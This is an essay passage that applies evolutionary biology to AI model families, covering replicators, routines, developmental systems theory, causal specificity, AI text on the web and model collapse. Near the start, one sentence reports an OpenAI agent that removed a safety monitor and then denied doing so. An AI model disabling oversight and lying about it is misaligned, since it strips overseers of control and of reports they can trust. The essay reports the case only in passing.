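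The models follow either text imperfectly. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company usually describes behavior between the present and three months ahead, so training may lag behind the text. Training can also teach the wrong behavior by accident, miss unusual situations, or produce the right answers for reasons that fail elsewhere. Constantin mentions a recent example, an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

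Such failures weaken the link between differences in the specification's text and differences in models' behavior. If OpenAI deletes a sentence about style, the next model may keep writing in the same style because its training data still contain many examples of it. The failures do not mean that people copied the specification badly, because a model's behavior is an effect of the text, as a deer's speed is an effect of its genes, and not another copy of it.

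OpenAI's Model Spec advised earlier models to show their work on hard calculations before answering. According to OpenAI, models now learn to do this through reinforcement learning, which made the passage unnecessary. A trait can therefore persist in a model family even when the means of transmitting it changes.

The interactor for a specification is the product that people use, because their reactions to it affect the next revision. OpenAI lists public feedback, problems found in testing, policy changes and new capabilities as the usual reasons for updates. But the Spec covers only the model, and ChatGPT also has memory, monitoring and other features, so users may complain about problems that no change to the Spec would fix.

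### Routines

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that a firm's routines act like genes. A routine is a regular way of doing something, such as testing a product or setting a price, and much of it may never be written down. When a firm opens a second factory, it can use the first factory's routines as a template. Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen later recast this view in Hull's terms, with routines as replicators and firms as interactors. They define a routine as a disposition that a group keeps even when it isn't acting on it, which answers the objection that a routine exists only while people perform it.

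OpenAI revises the Model Spec through a routine. Anyone at the company can comment or propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group drawn from many departments approves the final version. Following this routine produces another version of the Spec but not another copy of the routine, because the same people are only repeating the same process.

Copying a routine requires a second group to learn it. This could happen when a company sets up a new team or when employees leave for a competitor. The practice of writing a specification may have spread this way. Anthropic published one in 2023, OpenAI followed in 2024, and Constantin reports that Microsoft published its own AI rulebook in September 2026. But Microsoft could have reached the idea independently, or imitated the published documents without learning how either company writes or uses them.

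The case for routines is weakest on fidelity. No file records everything a good training team does, and newcomers may leave out steps whose purpose they don't understand. Staff also improve routines deliberately. Godfrey-Smith argues that culture stops being Darwinian when people draw on too many sources and handle the information too intelligently, because what they produce no longer resembles any particular earlier version. OpenAI's revision process, with dozens of contributors and many kinds of feedback, may come close to that point.

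Routines would evolve by selection if companies with better ones grew and taught them to more people, or if weaker companies closed and their routines disappeared. This could happen among AI companies, but there are few leading ones, and luck or access to money may affect their success more than any one routine does.

### Selection without replicators

Lewontin's conditions do not require copying, only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals. Tall parents, for example, tend to have tall children who are not copies of them. Godfrey-Smith concludes that natural selection does not need replicators. In sexual species, crossing over can also cut chromosomes within genes, so genes are less stable than Dawkins suggests. Godfrey-Smith adds that genes came late in evolution, as a result of cells suppressing conflict among their chromosomes. If so, cells evolved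 before genes of the modern kind.

In Gilestro's analysis of distillation, student models inherit facts and skills from a teacher model, even though nobody copies any part of the teacher.

Defenders of replicators can reply that resemblance is enough for a little evolution but not for complex adaptations, which need many small improvements to build up. A simple calculation supports them. Let *z* be how far a population's average trait lies above some default, such as the style that a company's usual training data would produce. Suppose that selection raises the average among parents by *s* in each generation, and that offspring keep a share *b* of their parents' distance from the default. The next generation's average is then

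*z*′ = *b*(*z* + *s*),

and it eventually settles at

*z*\* = *bs* / (1 − *b*).

If offspring keep half of the distance, repeated selection can move the population by no more than *s* in total, the amount that a single round adds among parents. The limit rises to 9*s* if they keep 90%, and to 99*s* if they keep 99%. Fidelity therefore limits how much adaptation can accumulate, as well as how fast.

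The calculation assumes that every generation moves back toward the same default. Errors that raise the trait as often as they lower it leave *b* at 1, so they make individuals less like their parents without undoing the population's gains. But most random errors in something complicated make it worse. If a replicator makes *k* copies and each is exact with probability *Q*, its exact type can maintain its numbers only if *kQ* is at least 1. Hintze's poor starting recipe was barely above this limit, making 24 copies of which about 5.5% were exact, or 1.3 on average.

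Longer texts need more accurate copying. If each byte is correct with probability *q*, a text of *L* bytes is correct with probability *Q* = *q<sup>L</sup>*. In the first experiment with the 1,791-byte recipe, 43 of 60 copies (about 72%) were exact. If errors are independent, that is roughly one error per 5,400 bytes. At that rate, only about 3.6% of copies of a recipe ten times as long would be exact. Biologists use the term "error catastrophe" for the failure that follows when copying is too unreliable.

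Fidelity can also be too high. An exact copy introduces no variation, so a model that only copied its own file could multiply but not evolve. Hintze found that selection can push a population toward this state. In the experiments where weights were the replicator, 12 populations stopped changing after the program that altered the weights acquired a comment mark that made the computer skip the crucial line. The unaltered offspring had an advantage because they carried no new fatal errors. When Hintze gave exact copies a fitness of zero to prevent this, all 80 further populations died out.

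The other populations in which weights were the replicator adapted poorly. There were 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, and each had to evolve a controller that catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. The controllers began at 50% accuracy, and the survivors averaged only 57% to 60% in runs of up to 5,000 generations. A line of text recipes reached 100% on the same task in 107 steps. It had a mechanism that concentrated variation in the controller's 64 letters, and on average 16 of 20 offspring were identical outside those letters. The comparison is not quite fair, because Hintze tested up to 20 offspring at every step of that line and kept one of the best. Still, it suggests that complex adaptation works best when the copying machinery stays the same while other parts vary.

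Open model families already have this arrangement. An operating system copies Qwen's weights, and fine-tuning cannot damage its copy command. People also usually adjust weights to get better answers on some task, rather than changing them at random, so the failures of Hintze's weight-copying populations are probably weak evidence about Qwen's derivatives.

The reply to Godfrey-Smith is therefore right about fidelity but does not show that only replicators can provide it. A developer could produce the same cautious manner in every release by testing each one and correcting it until it passed. Later releases would closely resemble earlier ones even if no weights passed between them. Something would still have to preserve the tests, but it could be a mixture of files, habits and people, with no single part that counts as the replicator. Some theorists go further and deny that any one inherited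 resource deserves special status.

### Dropping the question

Researchers can model selection among AI systems without naming a replicator. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) describes a population of two lineages whose behaviors stay fixed from generation to generation while their shares of the population change. Suppose one lineage takes a certain action 90% of the time and the other 50%. If the first lineage grows from a tenth of the population to half, the average rate of that action across the population rises from 54% to 70%. The calculation is the same whether weights, a recipe or a team of engineers keeps each lineage's behavior constant.

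*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) takes a similar approach. It defines a lineage as AI instances with a shared heritable policy, such as those of one model family or one training recipe. An instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, and the instances that continue into the next cycle count as offspring. Anthropic therefore increases the population whenever it puts Fable 5.2 on more machines, which would otherwise look like the growth of one individual. The definition suits questions about which policies control the most computing power, but it is less suited to asking where new policies come from, because running more copies of a model doesn't produce new policies.

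Researchers studying Qwen's derivatives can mostly set aside the question of whether the replicator is a whole file or a pattern within it. They can still measure how closely offspring resemble their parents and whether some kinds of model leave more derivatives than others.

Resemblance between releases in a succession such as Claude is harder to interpret without knowing its cause. If it comes from shared weights, it will probably weaken when Anthropic pretrains a new model. If it comes from the constitution, it could survive new weights but change when Anthropic rewrites the text. Resemblance alone does not show that selection has occurred in either case, since one release may simply have followed another.

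What carries a trait also affects how easily it can be stopped from spreading. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* summarizes a proposal to restrict the replication of AI systems and "treat model variants as genetic material". Such restrictions could contain a dangerous trait that passes only through weights, if those weights are not already public, but they would do much less to contain a trait that any developer can reproduce from a published recipe.

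## The whole development process as the thing inherited

Developmental systems theory starts from the fact that genes do nothing without a cell around them. Its supporters hold that an organism inherits all the resources that reliably come together to rebuild its life cycle, which they call its developmental system. A published recipe for training a model is similarly useless to a developer without data, computers and people who know how to train one. If the theory also applies to model families, it is a mistake to search for the one real replicator among weights, recipes, specifications and routines, because a new release could inherit the whole process that produced the previous one.

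The psychologist Susan Oyama supplied the main ideas of developmental systems theory. *The Ontogeny of Information* (2000), a revised edition of her 1985 book, argues that a person's nature is the product of development and nurture is the process that produces it, so the two are not rival influences. According to the encyclopedia article *Developmental Systems Theory* (2015), the theory's name comes from the title of a 1992 book on developmental psychology by Donald Ford and Richard Lerner, and others soon applied it to Oyama's critique.

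### Parity

Oyama's method is parity of reasoning, which holds that any reason that justifies giving genes a special role also justifies giving that role to anything else it applies to. For example, people may call a trait genetic because a difference in genes can change it. By the same reasoning, sex in many turtles would be a temperature trait, because the temperature of the nest determines whether an egg becomes male or female. *Causal Democracy and Causal Contributions in Developmental Systems Theory* (2000) describes the general pattern, in which people assign very different causal importance to factors with similar effects on an organism. In *Evolution's Eye* (2000), Oyama adds that the supposed justification for treating genes as special often results from having already treated them that way.

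The philosopher Paul Griffiths and the psychologist Russell Gray apply this method to the idea that genes carry the information for development. In information theory, a signal carries information about its source when the two are correlated while conditions in the channel between them stay fixed. Biologists usually treat the genes as the source and everything else as the channel. But Griffiths and Gray point out in *The Developmental Systems Perspective* that an investigator can swap the two. A biologist who raises genetically identical plants in different soils holds the genes constant, so the differences between the plants carry information about the soil.

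The same swap is possible in training. If a developer trains several models from the same starting weights, the differences between them carry information about the data when only the data varies, and about the code when only the code varies. A correlation between one resource and the resulting models therefore can't show that this resource holds the plan for a model and the others only carry it out.

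The resources still differ from one another. *Varieties of Parity* (Stegmann 2012) distinguishes several claims called parity, the most extreme of which is that genes play no distinctive causal role. Griffiths and Gray reject that claim because only genes serve as templates for proteins. They accept such differences but deny that these make genes the source of an organism's form and everything else mere raw material. Similarly, a supporter of parity can agree that a collection of text and a computer chip do quite different jobs in training.

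### Life cycles instead of replicators

In 1994 Griffiths and Gray proposed that the basic unit of evolution is the life cycle. In *Developmental Systems Theory as a Process Theory*, Griffiths and Stotz quote Griffiths and Gray's account of a lineage as a series of developmental cycles, each started by one or more earlier cycles. Small changes enter along the way, and evolution occurs when some variants of the cycle reproduce more successfully than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a radical alternative to the division between replicators and interactors, because the evolving unit is the whole developing system.

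On Griffiths and Gray's definition, an organism inherits any resource that is reliably present in successive generations and helps explain why each generation resembles the last. Besides genes, this includes cell membranes, the chemical environment of an ant nest, and cultural traditions.

One of their examples is the fire ant *Solenopsis invicta*. Some colonies have a single large queen and others have many small ones. When researchers moved eggs between the two types, the young queens developed according to the colony that raised them and then founded colonies of that type. The early studies found no significant genetic difference, so the colony's chemical signals seemed to pass the trait on. But Wang and colleagues found in 2013 that a large block of linked genes determines whether a colony has one queen or many, so the ants are a much weaker example than they first seemed.

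Aphids are a better example. They depend on *Buchnera* bacteria, which mothers pass to their eggs or embryos. The bacteria let aphids live on plants that would not otherwise nourish them. Two lines of aphids with the same genes can differ in fitness because they carry different bacteria. This meets Lewontin's conditions without any genetic difference between the aphids, although the bacteria have genes of their own.

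Cross-fostering, the method used on the ants, would also work on models. To find out why two releases from one company are alike, researchers could train the same starting weights on that company's data and on a competitor's, then repeat the test with the other resources. Outsiders can do this with small open models but not with Claude, whose weights and data are private.

On the life-cycle view, descent doesn't require copied weights. Suppose Anthropic trained Fable 5.2 from random weights but used data that Fable 5.1 had written, tests designed around 5.1's failures, and most of the same code. Fable 5.2 would be a later round of the same cycle, whether or not 5.1 counted as its parent on Godfrey-Smith's or Griesemer's account. But the life-cycle view doesn't make the parent easier to identify, because Anthropic was also developing Opus and Sonnet models, probably with many of the same resources,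 so the cycles overlap.

### Channels and extended replicators

Other biologists accept that much more than genes is inherited but prefer to sort it by mechanism. In *Evolution in Four Dimensions* (2005), Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb distinguish four kinds of inheritance. Genetic inheritance passes on DNA sequences. Epigenetic inheritance passes on other cell states, such as chemical marks that affect which genes are active. Animals also inherit behavior by learning from one another, and humans inherit through symbols, mainly language. Three of these have rough counterparts in AI, though epigenetic inheritance has no obvious one. Copying Qwen's weights is closest to genetic inheritance, training on Claude's answers resembles learning by imitation, and a constitution is a form of symbolic inheritance.

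Dividing inheritance into separate channels lets researchers ask how faithful each one is. Oyama objects that developmental resources make an organism only in combination, and replaces the channels with a single changing system. Griffiths and Gray accept dividing the system for a particular study, but they don't think the divisions belong in the basic theory. One of their reasons is that adding a form of inheritance multiplies the possible combinations. Five Qwen base models and five sets of fine-tuning data can produce 25 derivatives, and a researcher who studied the bases and the data separately would not see how particular pairs behave.

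Kim Sterelny, Kelly Smith and Michael Dickison proposed a compromise in *The Extended Replicator* (1996). They kept the concept of replicators but argued that some replicators are not genes. A non-genetic resource qualifies if it is copied from one generation to the next and has the function of making offspring develop in a certain way. This could include a bird's inherited song but excludes sunlight.

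Griffiths and Gray think this leaves out something that matters in evolution. Some cuckoos imprint on the species that raises them and later lay their eggs in its nests. Two lines of cuckoos could have the same genes and imprinting mechanism, yet one could do better because it happens to be attached to a better host. The cuckoos do not produce their hosts, and the host species does not multiply when the cuckoos succeed. The relationship between them does recur, but Griffiths and Gray consider it absurd to call a relationship a replicator.

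An AI developer could have a similar advantage. Suppose one company holds an exclusive license to a newspaper's archive and trains every release on it. The archive exists whether or not the company makes another model. On the compromise view, the archive isn't a replicator, although the license might be, since the company can renew it. On the life-cycle view, the company's models inherit the relationship to the archive, which could help explain why they outlast their competitors. The life-cycle view seems to describe the advantage better. The compromise view is more useful for asking where new variants come from, because changes can accumulate in a resource as it is copied but not in the archive as it is used.

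### What comes together to make one model

Griffiths and Gray classify resources by how they become available. Parents make some, such as the mounds that male brush turkeys build to incubate their eggs. A whole population makes others. Many eucalyptus seeds germinate only after a bushfire has scorched them, and the trees make fires more frequent by dropping resinous litter and strips of bark. Others merely persist, such as the empty shells that hermit crabs live in. The table applies this division to a large language model. "Remade" means the developer or its models copy the resource or produce it again for the next model.

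| Resource | What it contributes | Remade or merely persistent? | Clearly inherited on the compromise view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text in the corpus | Most of the model's language and factual knowledge | Persistent; mostly outsiders write it | No |
| Labels, grades and text from earlier models | Style, judgments and some skills | Remade whenever staff run an earlier model for this purpose | Yes |
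| Tokenizer | The way text divides into tokens | Remade; the developer copies it or builds a new one | Yes, if copied |
| Training code | The procedure and its settings | Remade; people and models copy and edit it | Yes |
| Specification | A description of the intended behavior | Remade, by revision or from a blank page | Yes, if revised |
| Evaluations | Test results that staff use to choose between checkpoints | Remade; staff reuse old tests and add new ones | Yes, for the old tests |
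| Human raters | Scores for the model's answers | The people persist; the developer copies their instructions | Only the instructions |
| Hardware and electricity | Computation | Persistent; the developer buys them | No |

The boundary is blurry. The web persists without any particular model family, but it contains text that earlier models wrote. Google designs some of its own chips, so its hardware is partly remade. If a developer keeps the same raters for years, those raters carry over habits that the written instructions don't mention.

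The table also treats the developer's staff as part of the lineage. Someone who thinks a lineage of models can include only models would move most of the "remade" resources to the other side of the table, since people revise the specification and choose the tests. Only the work of earlier models, such as labels and code, would remain. This choice matters more for AI than for turkeys because engineers are not earlier versions of Claude, while a turkey belongs to the same lineage as the eggs in its mound.

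### Models that help build their successors

Earlier models now do a growing share of the work of developing new ones. They supply training data, grade answers during post-training, and write much of the software that trains the next model.

According to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organizational investment.

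In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two accounts are partly compatible. AI help could be a major cause of recent gains without speeding up progress if each gain takes more work than the last, and the October account covers an earlier period. Still, the accounts give different impressions of how much the models contribute, and the measurements support the more cautious one.

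The 88% figure shows that Gemini's cycle still depends on people at most steps. This is a reason not to describe Gemini as a model that reproduces itself, though developmental systems theorists would not see it as an objection to inheritance, because they already include people among the resources. The 12% of changes that need no human are probably the more routine ones, so they may not be typical.

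Neither account shows how far Gemini's successors inherit its traits. A model could write all the code for its successor and still pass on almost none of its traits if the code only carried out other people's designs. Under Griffiths and Gray's definition, a model's help counts as inheritance only if it recurs from one release to the next and partly explains why the releases are alike.

### Is electricity inherited too?

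Critics object that a developmental system has no boundary. For example, every Claude release has needed electricity for its training, so Claude would seem to inherit electricity. This example would not trouble Griffiths and Gray, because they explicitly include gravity and sunlight among the resources that organisms can use in their development.

They do leave some things out. A description of a lineage's typical developmental system covers only what reliably recurs, so a power cut that spoiled one training run would not belong in it. They also keep a place for an outside world. If Œ<sub>pop</sub> stands for a population of developmental systems and *E* for the physical environment outside them, the rate of evolutionary change is

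dŒ<sub>pop</sub>/d*t* = *f*(Œ<sub>pop</sub>, *E*).

Both terms matter because each generation changes the resources it leaves to the next, and outside events change them too. Eucalyptus trees promote bushfires, for example, but Australia's drying climate also altered how the trees and fires evolved together. In AI, a developer's decision to reuse synthetic data would be a change from within, while a shortage of chips would come from outside.

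An outside change affects evolution only if it affects development. The amount of dissolved limestone in drinking water varies widely across Britain, generally without any ecological significance, but much smaller differences in lead would matter a great deal. Whether a data center runs on solar or nuclear power is like the limestone, because the finished weights do not depend on it.

Oyama draws a more useful distinction between two senses of inheritance: the resources that an individual needs to develop, and the differences between individuals in a population. Electricity is inherited in the first sense but usually not in the second, because every model family has it. A resource that all the models share equally can't explain why Claude models resemble one another more than they resemble Qwen models.

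Electrical power could still matter for selection if some companies had a better supply than others. When shells are scarce, hermit crabs that are better at finding them leave more offspring. Similarly, if power became scarce, a company with long-term contracts could train more models than its competitors. The advantage would last from one release to the next as long as the contracts did. So the boundary of what is inherited depends on which trait or advantage is in question.

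That may be enough for studying inheritance, but the theory also needs a way to identify a series of events as a single lineage. Griffiths and Stotz recognize that this takes a principle for distinguishing a process from others that cross it. They use the process's purpose, which for an organism is roughly to produce more of its kind. This principle is hard to apply to a language model, because its training serves the purposes of the company and its customers.

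### Dials and switches

Another objection is that, although many resources are inherited, they are not equally important. In *Causation in Biology* (2010), the philosopher James Woodward contrasts the dial of a radio with its power switch. Both are causes of what the listener hears, but each position of the dial brings in a different station, while the switch only determines whether there is any sound. Woodward calls a cause specific when its many different states lead to many different states of the effect, as with the dial.

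Griffiths, Stotz and colleagues later turned this into a measurement, in *Measuring Causal Specificity* (2015). They imagine an investigator who sets the cause *X* to various values and records the effect *Y*. The specificity is

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*).

Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the effect before knowing how the investigator set the cause, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A radio dial that reaches 16 equally likely stations has a specificity of 4 bits. A switch that is equally likely to be on or off has a specificity of only 1 bit, however essential it is.

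Griffiths and Gray had already warned against counting possible states instead of the different results they produce. They were replying to John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who argued that genes and language are special because their parts can combine in an unlimited number of ways, while most other kinds of inheritance allow only a few states. DNA has 64 three-letter "words", or codons, but they produce only 21 different results, 20 amino acids and a stop signal, because many codons have the same meaning. If all codons are equally likely, specifying one takes 6 bits but gives only about 4.2 bits of information about the result.

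The next table applies the measure to a simplified case. A developer can include or leave out each of ten subjects, which gives 1,024 possible sets of training data, and the model learns exactly the subjects included. Within each row of the table, all settings are equally likely, and the developer holds everything else fixed.

| What the developer varies | Number of settings | What differs in the result | Specificity |
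|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1,024 selections of subjects | Which subjects the model knows | 10 bits |
| Starting weights, already trained | 1,024 base models that know different subjects, with no further training | Which subjects the model knows | 10 bits |
| Starting weights, random | 1,024 random seeds | Nothing about which subjects it knows | 0 bits |
| Amount of hardware | 8 sizes of computer cluster | 8 levels of overall ability | 3 bits |
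| Make of chip | 2 makes that run the same program | Nothing noticeable | 0 bits |
| Electricity | On or off | Whether there is a model at all | 1 bit |

Real training data is much more like the dial than the switch, because a developer can change which languages, subjects and styles a model learns by changing the data, and can combine these changes in very many ways. The comparison is imperfect, since removing one web page from an enormous corpus will usually have no noticeable effect, and two collections of text on the same subject may teach a model much the same things.

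The result for weights depends on whether they are already trained. Someone making a Qwen derivative would usually get a different model by starting from a different base model, because light fine-tuning leaves most of what the base model learned in place. When a developer trains from scratch, changing the random starting weights alters the final weights almost completely but changes the model's general abilities very little. The result therefore also depends on which effect is measured. If the effect were the exact contents of the weights file, the random seeds in the table would score 10 bits instead of none.

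Random starting weights can still matter for some traits. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, giving the teacher and student the same starting weights helped hidden preferences pass between them in Pythia models, but not in OLMo models.

No model can be trained without hardware, though changing the make of chip should make little difference if the program stays the same. More hardware allows a developer to train a larger model on more text, so the amount of hardware affects how capable a model is, but not which language it speaks or how cautious it is. A change in hardware can also lead developers to redesign the model to suit the new chips, but then the redesign accounts for most of the specific differences.

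The objection succeeds against any version of the theory that treats all resources as equally informative. Few of its supporters hold that version, and Griffiths and Stotz use specificity themselves, arguing that it is often spread over several causes. In animals and plants, for example, a cell can make different proteins from a single gene by cutting and joining the gene's copy in different ways, and other molecules help determine which protein it makes. The specific causes of a language model's behavior are also spread over its data, its starting weights if they are already trained, and the scoring rules used in post-training.

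To explain a family resemblance in a particular trait, a resource must be both inherited and specific. It must carry over from one model to the next, and differences in it must change that trait. If a company gathered entirely new data for every release, the data would shape each model in detail but would not make it resemble the last one. A file of training settings may pass unchanged through ten releases but affect only how quickly the models learn.

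The amount of code that models write is a poor guide to how much their successors inherit from them. If Gemini writes a program that loads training data, the successor will be much the same as if a human or another company's model had written a different program for the same job. But when an earlier model grades a million answers, its preferences affect which kinds of answer the successor learns to give, so a different grader could lead to a noticeably different model even with the same code and corpus. A family could keep its manner for many releases while people wrote all of the training code, and lose it in one release if the developer switched to another family's model for the grading.

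## How models' outputs change the data their successors learn from

Developers train models on text from the public web, and models write a growing share of that text. A model can therefore influence later ones even if no developer deliberately trains on its outputs. Many organisms also leave their descendants an altered environment. For example, beavers build dams, and later beavers live in the resulting ponds.

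### Niche construction and ecological inheritance

*An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) defines niche construction as the process by which organisms modify their own and each other's evolutionary niches, where a population's niche is the sum of all the selection pressures on it. The idea goes back to Lewontin, who argued that organisms change their surroundings as well as adapt to them. The biologist John Odling-Smee coined the term and later developed the theory with Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman.

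Odling-Smee also introduced the concept of ecological inheritance, in which organisms leave their descendants a modified environment as well as their genes. A beaver's dam and pond can outlast the beaver and continue to affect selection on later beavers' traits, such as social behavior and vulnerability to disease.

Laland and colleagues give two criteria for niche construction. An organism must significantly modify its environment, and the modification must influence selection on that organism or another. If a population evolves in response, this is evolution by niche construction. Ecological inheritance also requires the change to last long enough to affect later organisms. Dairy farming meets all these criteria, because it led to the spread of gene variants that let adults digest milk.

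Dawkins's extended phenotype is a narrower concept than niche construction. As Laland and colleagues describe it, an extended phenotype is an adaptation that genes produce outside the body of their carrier. A beaver's dam qualifies if gene variants for better dams spread because the dams benefit the beavers that carry them. The change must therefore help the genes that caused it, which niche construction does not require. Niche construction can result from learned behavior, such as farming, or from a by-product, such as the soil that desert snails create when they eat lichens growing inside rocks. It also includes a dam's effects on traits unrelated to dam building.

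Biologists disagree about how important niche construction is. Evolutionary theory usually recognizes four processes: selection, drift, mutation and migration. According to *The Niche Construction Perspective*, skeptics regard niche construction as one of many possible causes of these processes, rather than as a fifth process. The tests work equally well whichever view is right.

For AI, a more important distinction is between changing how organisms develop and changing which of them succeed. *Why developmental niche construction is not selective niche construction* defines the selective niche by the factors that determine the relative fitness of competing types. Milk in a child's diet affects how that child develops, but it changes selection only if people who can digest milk as adults leave more children than people who can't. Laland and colleagues use "ecological inheritance" broadly enough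 to cover both kinds of change, but only changed selection is niche construction in the strict sense. AI text on the web could easily change what every new model learns without changing which models succeed.

### How model text reaches later models

The process starts when someone publishes text that a model wrote or edited. A crawler, a program that follows links and copies the pages it finds, adds the text to a collection. A developer filters the collection, for example by removing menus, duplicates and low-quality pages, and trains a new model on the rest.

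People choose which answers to publish, so AI text on the web is not a random sample of what models write. That text can also take a long time to reach a later model's training data. Fable 5 came out in the same month that Fable 5.1's training data ended, so very little of Fable 5's writing could have reached Fable 5.1 through the web. Text from older Claude models had much more time to reach it.

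Many developers have trained models on data from Common Crawl, an organization that has regularly copied much of the public web since 2008 and published the copies. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) reports that the documented training data of GPT-3, the first Llama and other models included Common Crawl. It also reports that the developers of Llama, GPT and Phi, Microsoft's family of small models, reused some old data for new versions and added more recent material. Reports on new models have given much less detail since 2023, so it is hard to check whether this is still the usual practice.

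### How much of the web is AI text

Three studies estimated how common AI writing is online using AI detectors, programs that look for statistical patterns typical of such writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined about 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, also drew on Common Crawl but used only English pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published English pages from the Internet Archive.

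| Study | Pages | Date | Share that AI wrote or edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, old and new | August 2026 | About 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, old and new | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, old and new | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Over a third |
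| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly published | Mid-2025 | About 35% |

New pages have a higher share than the web as a whole because the web still contains many pages from before ChatGPT. The fourth row may not be representative, since only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and the Pew Research Center notes that these are not a random subset.

The second and third rows are harder to reconcile. Both teams used the detector Open Pangram on pages from Common Crawl, but one estimate is more than three times the other. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages that the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for its mistakes. The simplest version of such a correction is

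*p* = (*f* − *a*) / (*c* − *a*),

where *p* is the true share of AI pages, *f* is the share flagged, *c* is the share of AI pages that the detector catches, and *a* is the share of human pages that it flags by mistake. In the Pew data, the detector flagged about 1% of .com pages before ChatGPT existed, so *a* is probably near 0.01. If the detector catches 90% of AI pages, the corrected share is still about 10%. To turn 10% into 32.8%, it would have to miss more than 70% of them. Correction alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. The teams probably also differed in how much AI editing a page needed in order to count.

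They agree, however, that AI text is most common on .com sites, less common on .org sites and rarest on .edu and .gov sites. Visokay and colleagues estimate that its share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. Most of the increase came from small, poorly connected sites, such as those of local businesses. In August 2026 the share was 27.5% among the least connected sites and 11.6% among the most connected, so a developer that favored well-connected sites would collect a smaller share of AI text than the overall figure.

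In Dolezal and colleagues' sample of web pages, AI pages were more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and much more positive in tone. Months with more AI text had less variety of meaning overall. The researchers found no significant decline in factual accuracy or variety of style, although most Americans they surveyed expected both to decline.

Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes became about twice as common on recently published pages between early 2023 and early 2026, as did a list of words that AI models favor, such as "delve" and "tapestry". People who read a lot of AI-written text might pick up this wording and use it in speech. The counts can't show whether this has happened, because they include pages that AI wrote. Recordings of unscripted conversation from before and after 2022 would be better evidence.

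### Model collapse

If models learn from other models' output for many generations, errors could build up. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls the result model collapse. A model first loses the rare parts of the original data, which is early collapse. By late collapse, its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

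Errors can accumulate when finite samples lose rare items by chance, which Gilestro analyzes as genetic drift. Shumailov and colleagues point out that errors can accumulate even with unlimited samples, because the training procedure can introduce biases or the model may be too simple to represent the data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to the heights of a group of children and adults may be centered on a height that few of them have.

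They tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a data set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models predicted the original articles less well. Their output included more of the text that the first model was likely to produce, but also some that it would almost never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

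In the harsher version of this experiment, each generation's data completely replaced the previous data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that data on the real web accumulate instead. They trained series of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the earlier data, prediction error rose with every generation. When the new stories were added to the old ones, error stayed the same or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so keeping the original data helped even though it was AI text.

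The mathematics of a simple case shows why accumulation helps. Suppose that each generation fits a straight line to noisy data produced by the previous line, and that the noise in one batch of data adds an error of *e*. If every batch replaces the last, the errors add up to *ne* after *n* generations. If the batches accumulate, the *i*th batch is only 1/*i* of the data, so its noise moves the line 1/*i* as far and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. The total is

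*e*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) < *eπ*²/6 ≈ 1.64*e*.

After 100 generations, the error is 100*e* with replacement but less than 1.64*e* with accumulation. Only part of this benefit comes from having more data. If developers replaced all the old data with ever larger synthetic sets, the *i*th generation would add *e*/*i* to the error. The total would reach about 5.2*e* after 100 generations and keep growing without limit.

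Accumulation worked less well in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments with images of faces, where error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* gives a more hopeful theoretical result, that generations of networks learning from one another's outputs can settle on a stable, structured data set. These networks are linear, though, and much simpler than language models.

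### Many families, one web

Most research on model collapse follows a single line of models, but the web contains text from many. Vu and colleagues gave three copies of a small language model their own private data, on science, mathematics and school science questions respectively, and retrained them for 15 rounds. When half of the training data came from the models' pooled outputs, the models got better at one another's subjects, but their performance also became more alike.

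*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) analyzes this as a network in which each link represents one model's use of another's outputs. Suppose two models would write answers averaging 100 and 200 words if each trained only on its developer's own data. If half of each model's training data instead comes from a pool to which both models contribute equally, the pool averages 150 words, and the models' averages move to 125 and 175 and stay there. More generally, if each developer uses *λ* parts of pooled text for every part of its own, the difference shrinks to 1/(1 + *λ*) of its original size. If a quarter of the data came from the pool, roughly the share of AI text on the web, three quarters of the difference would remain.

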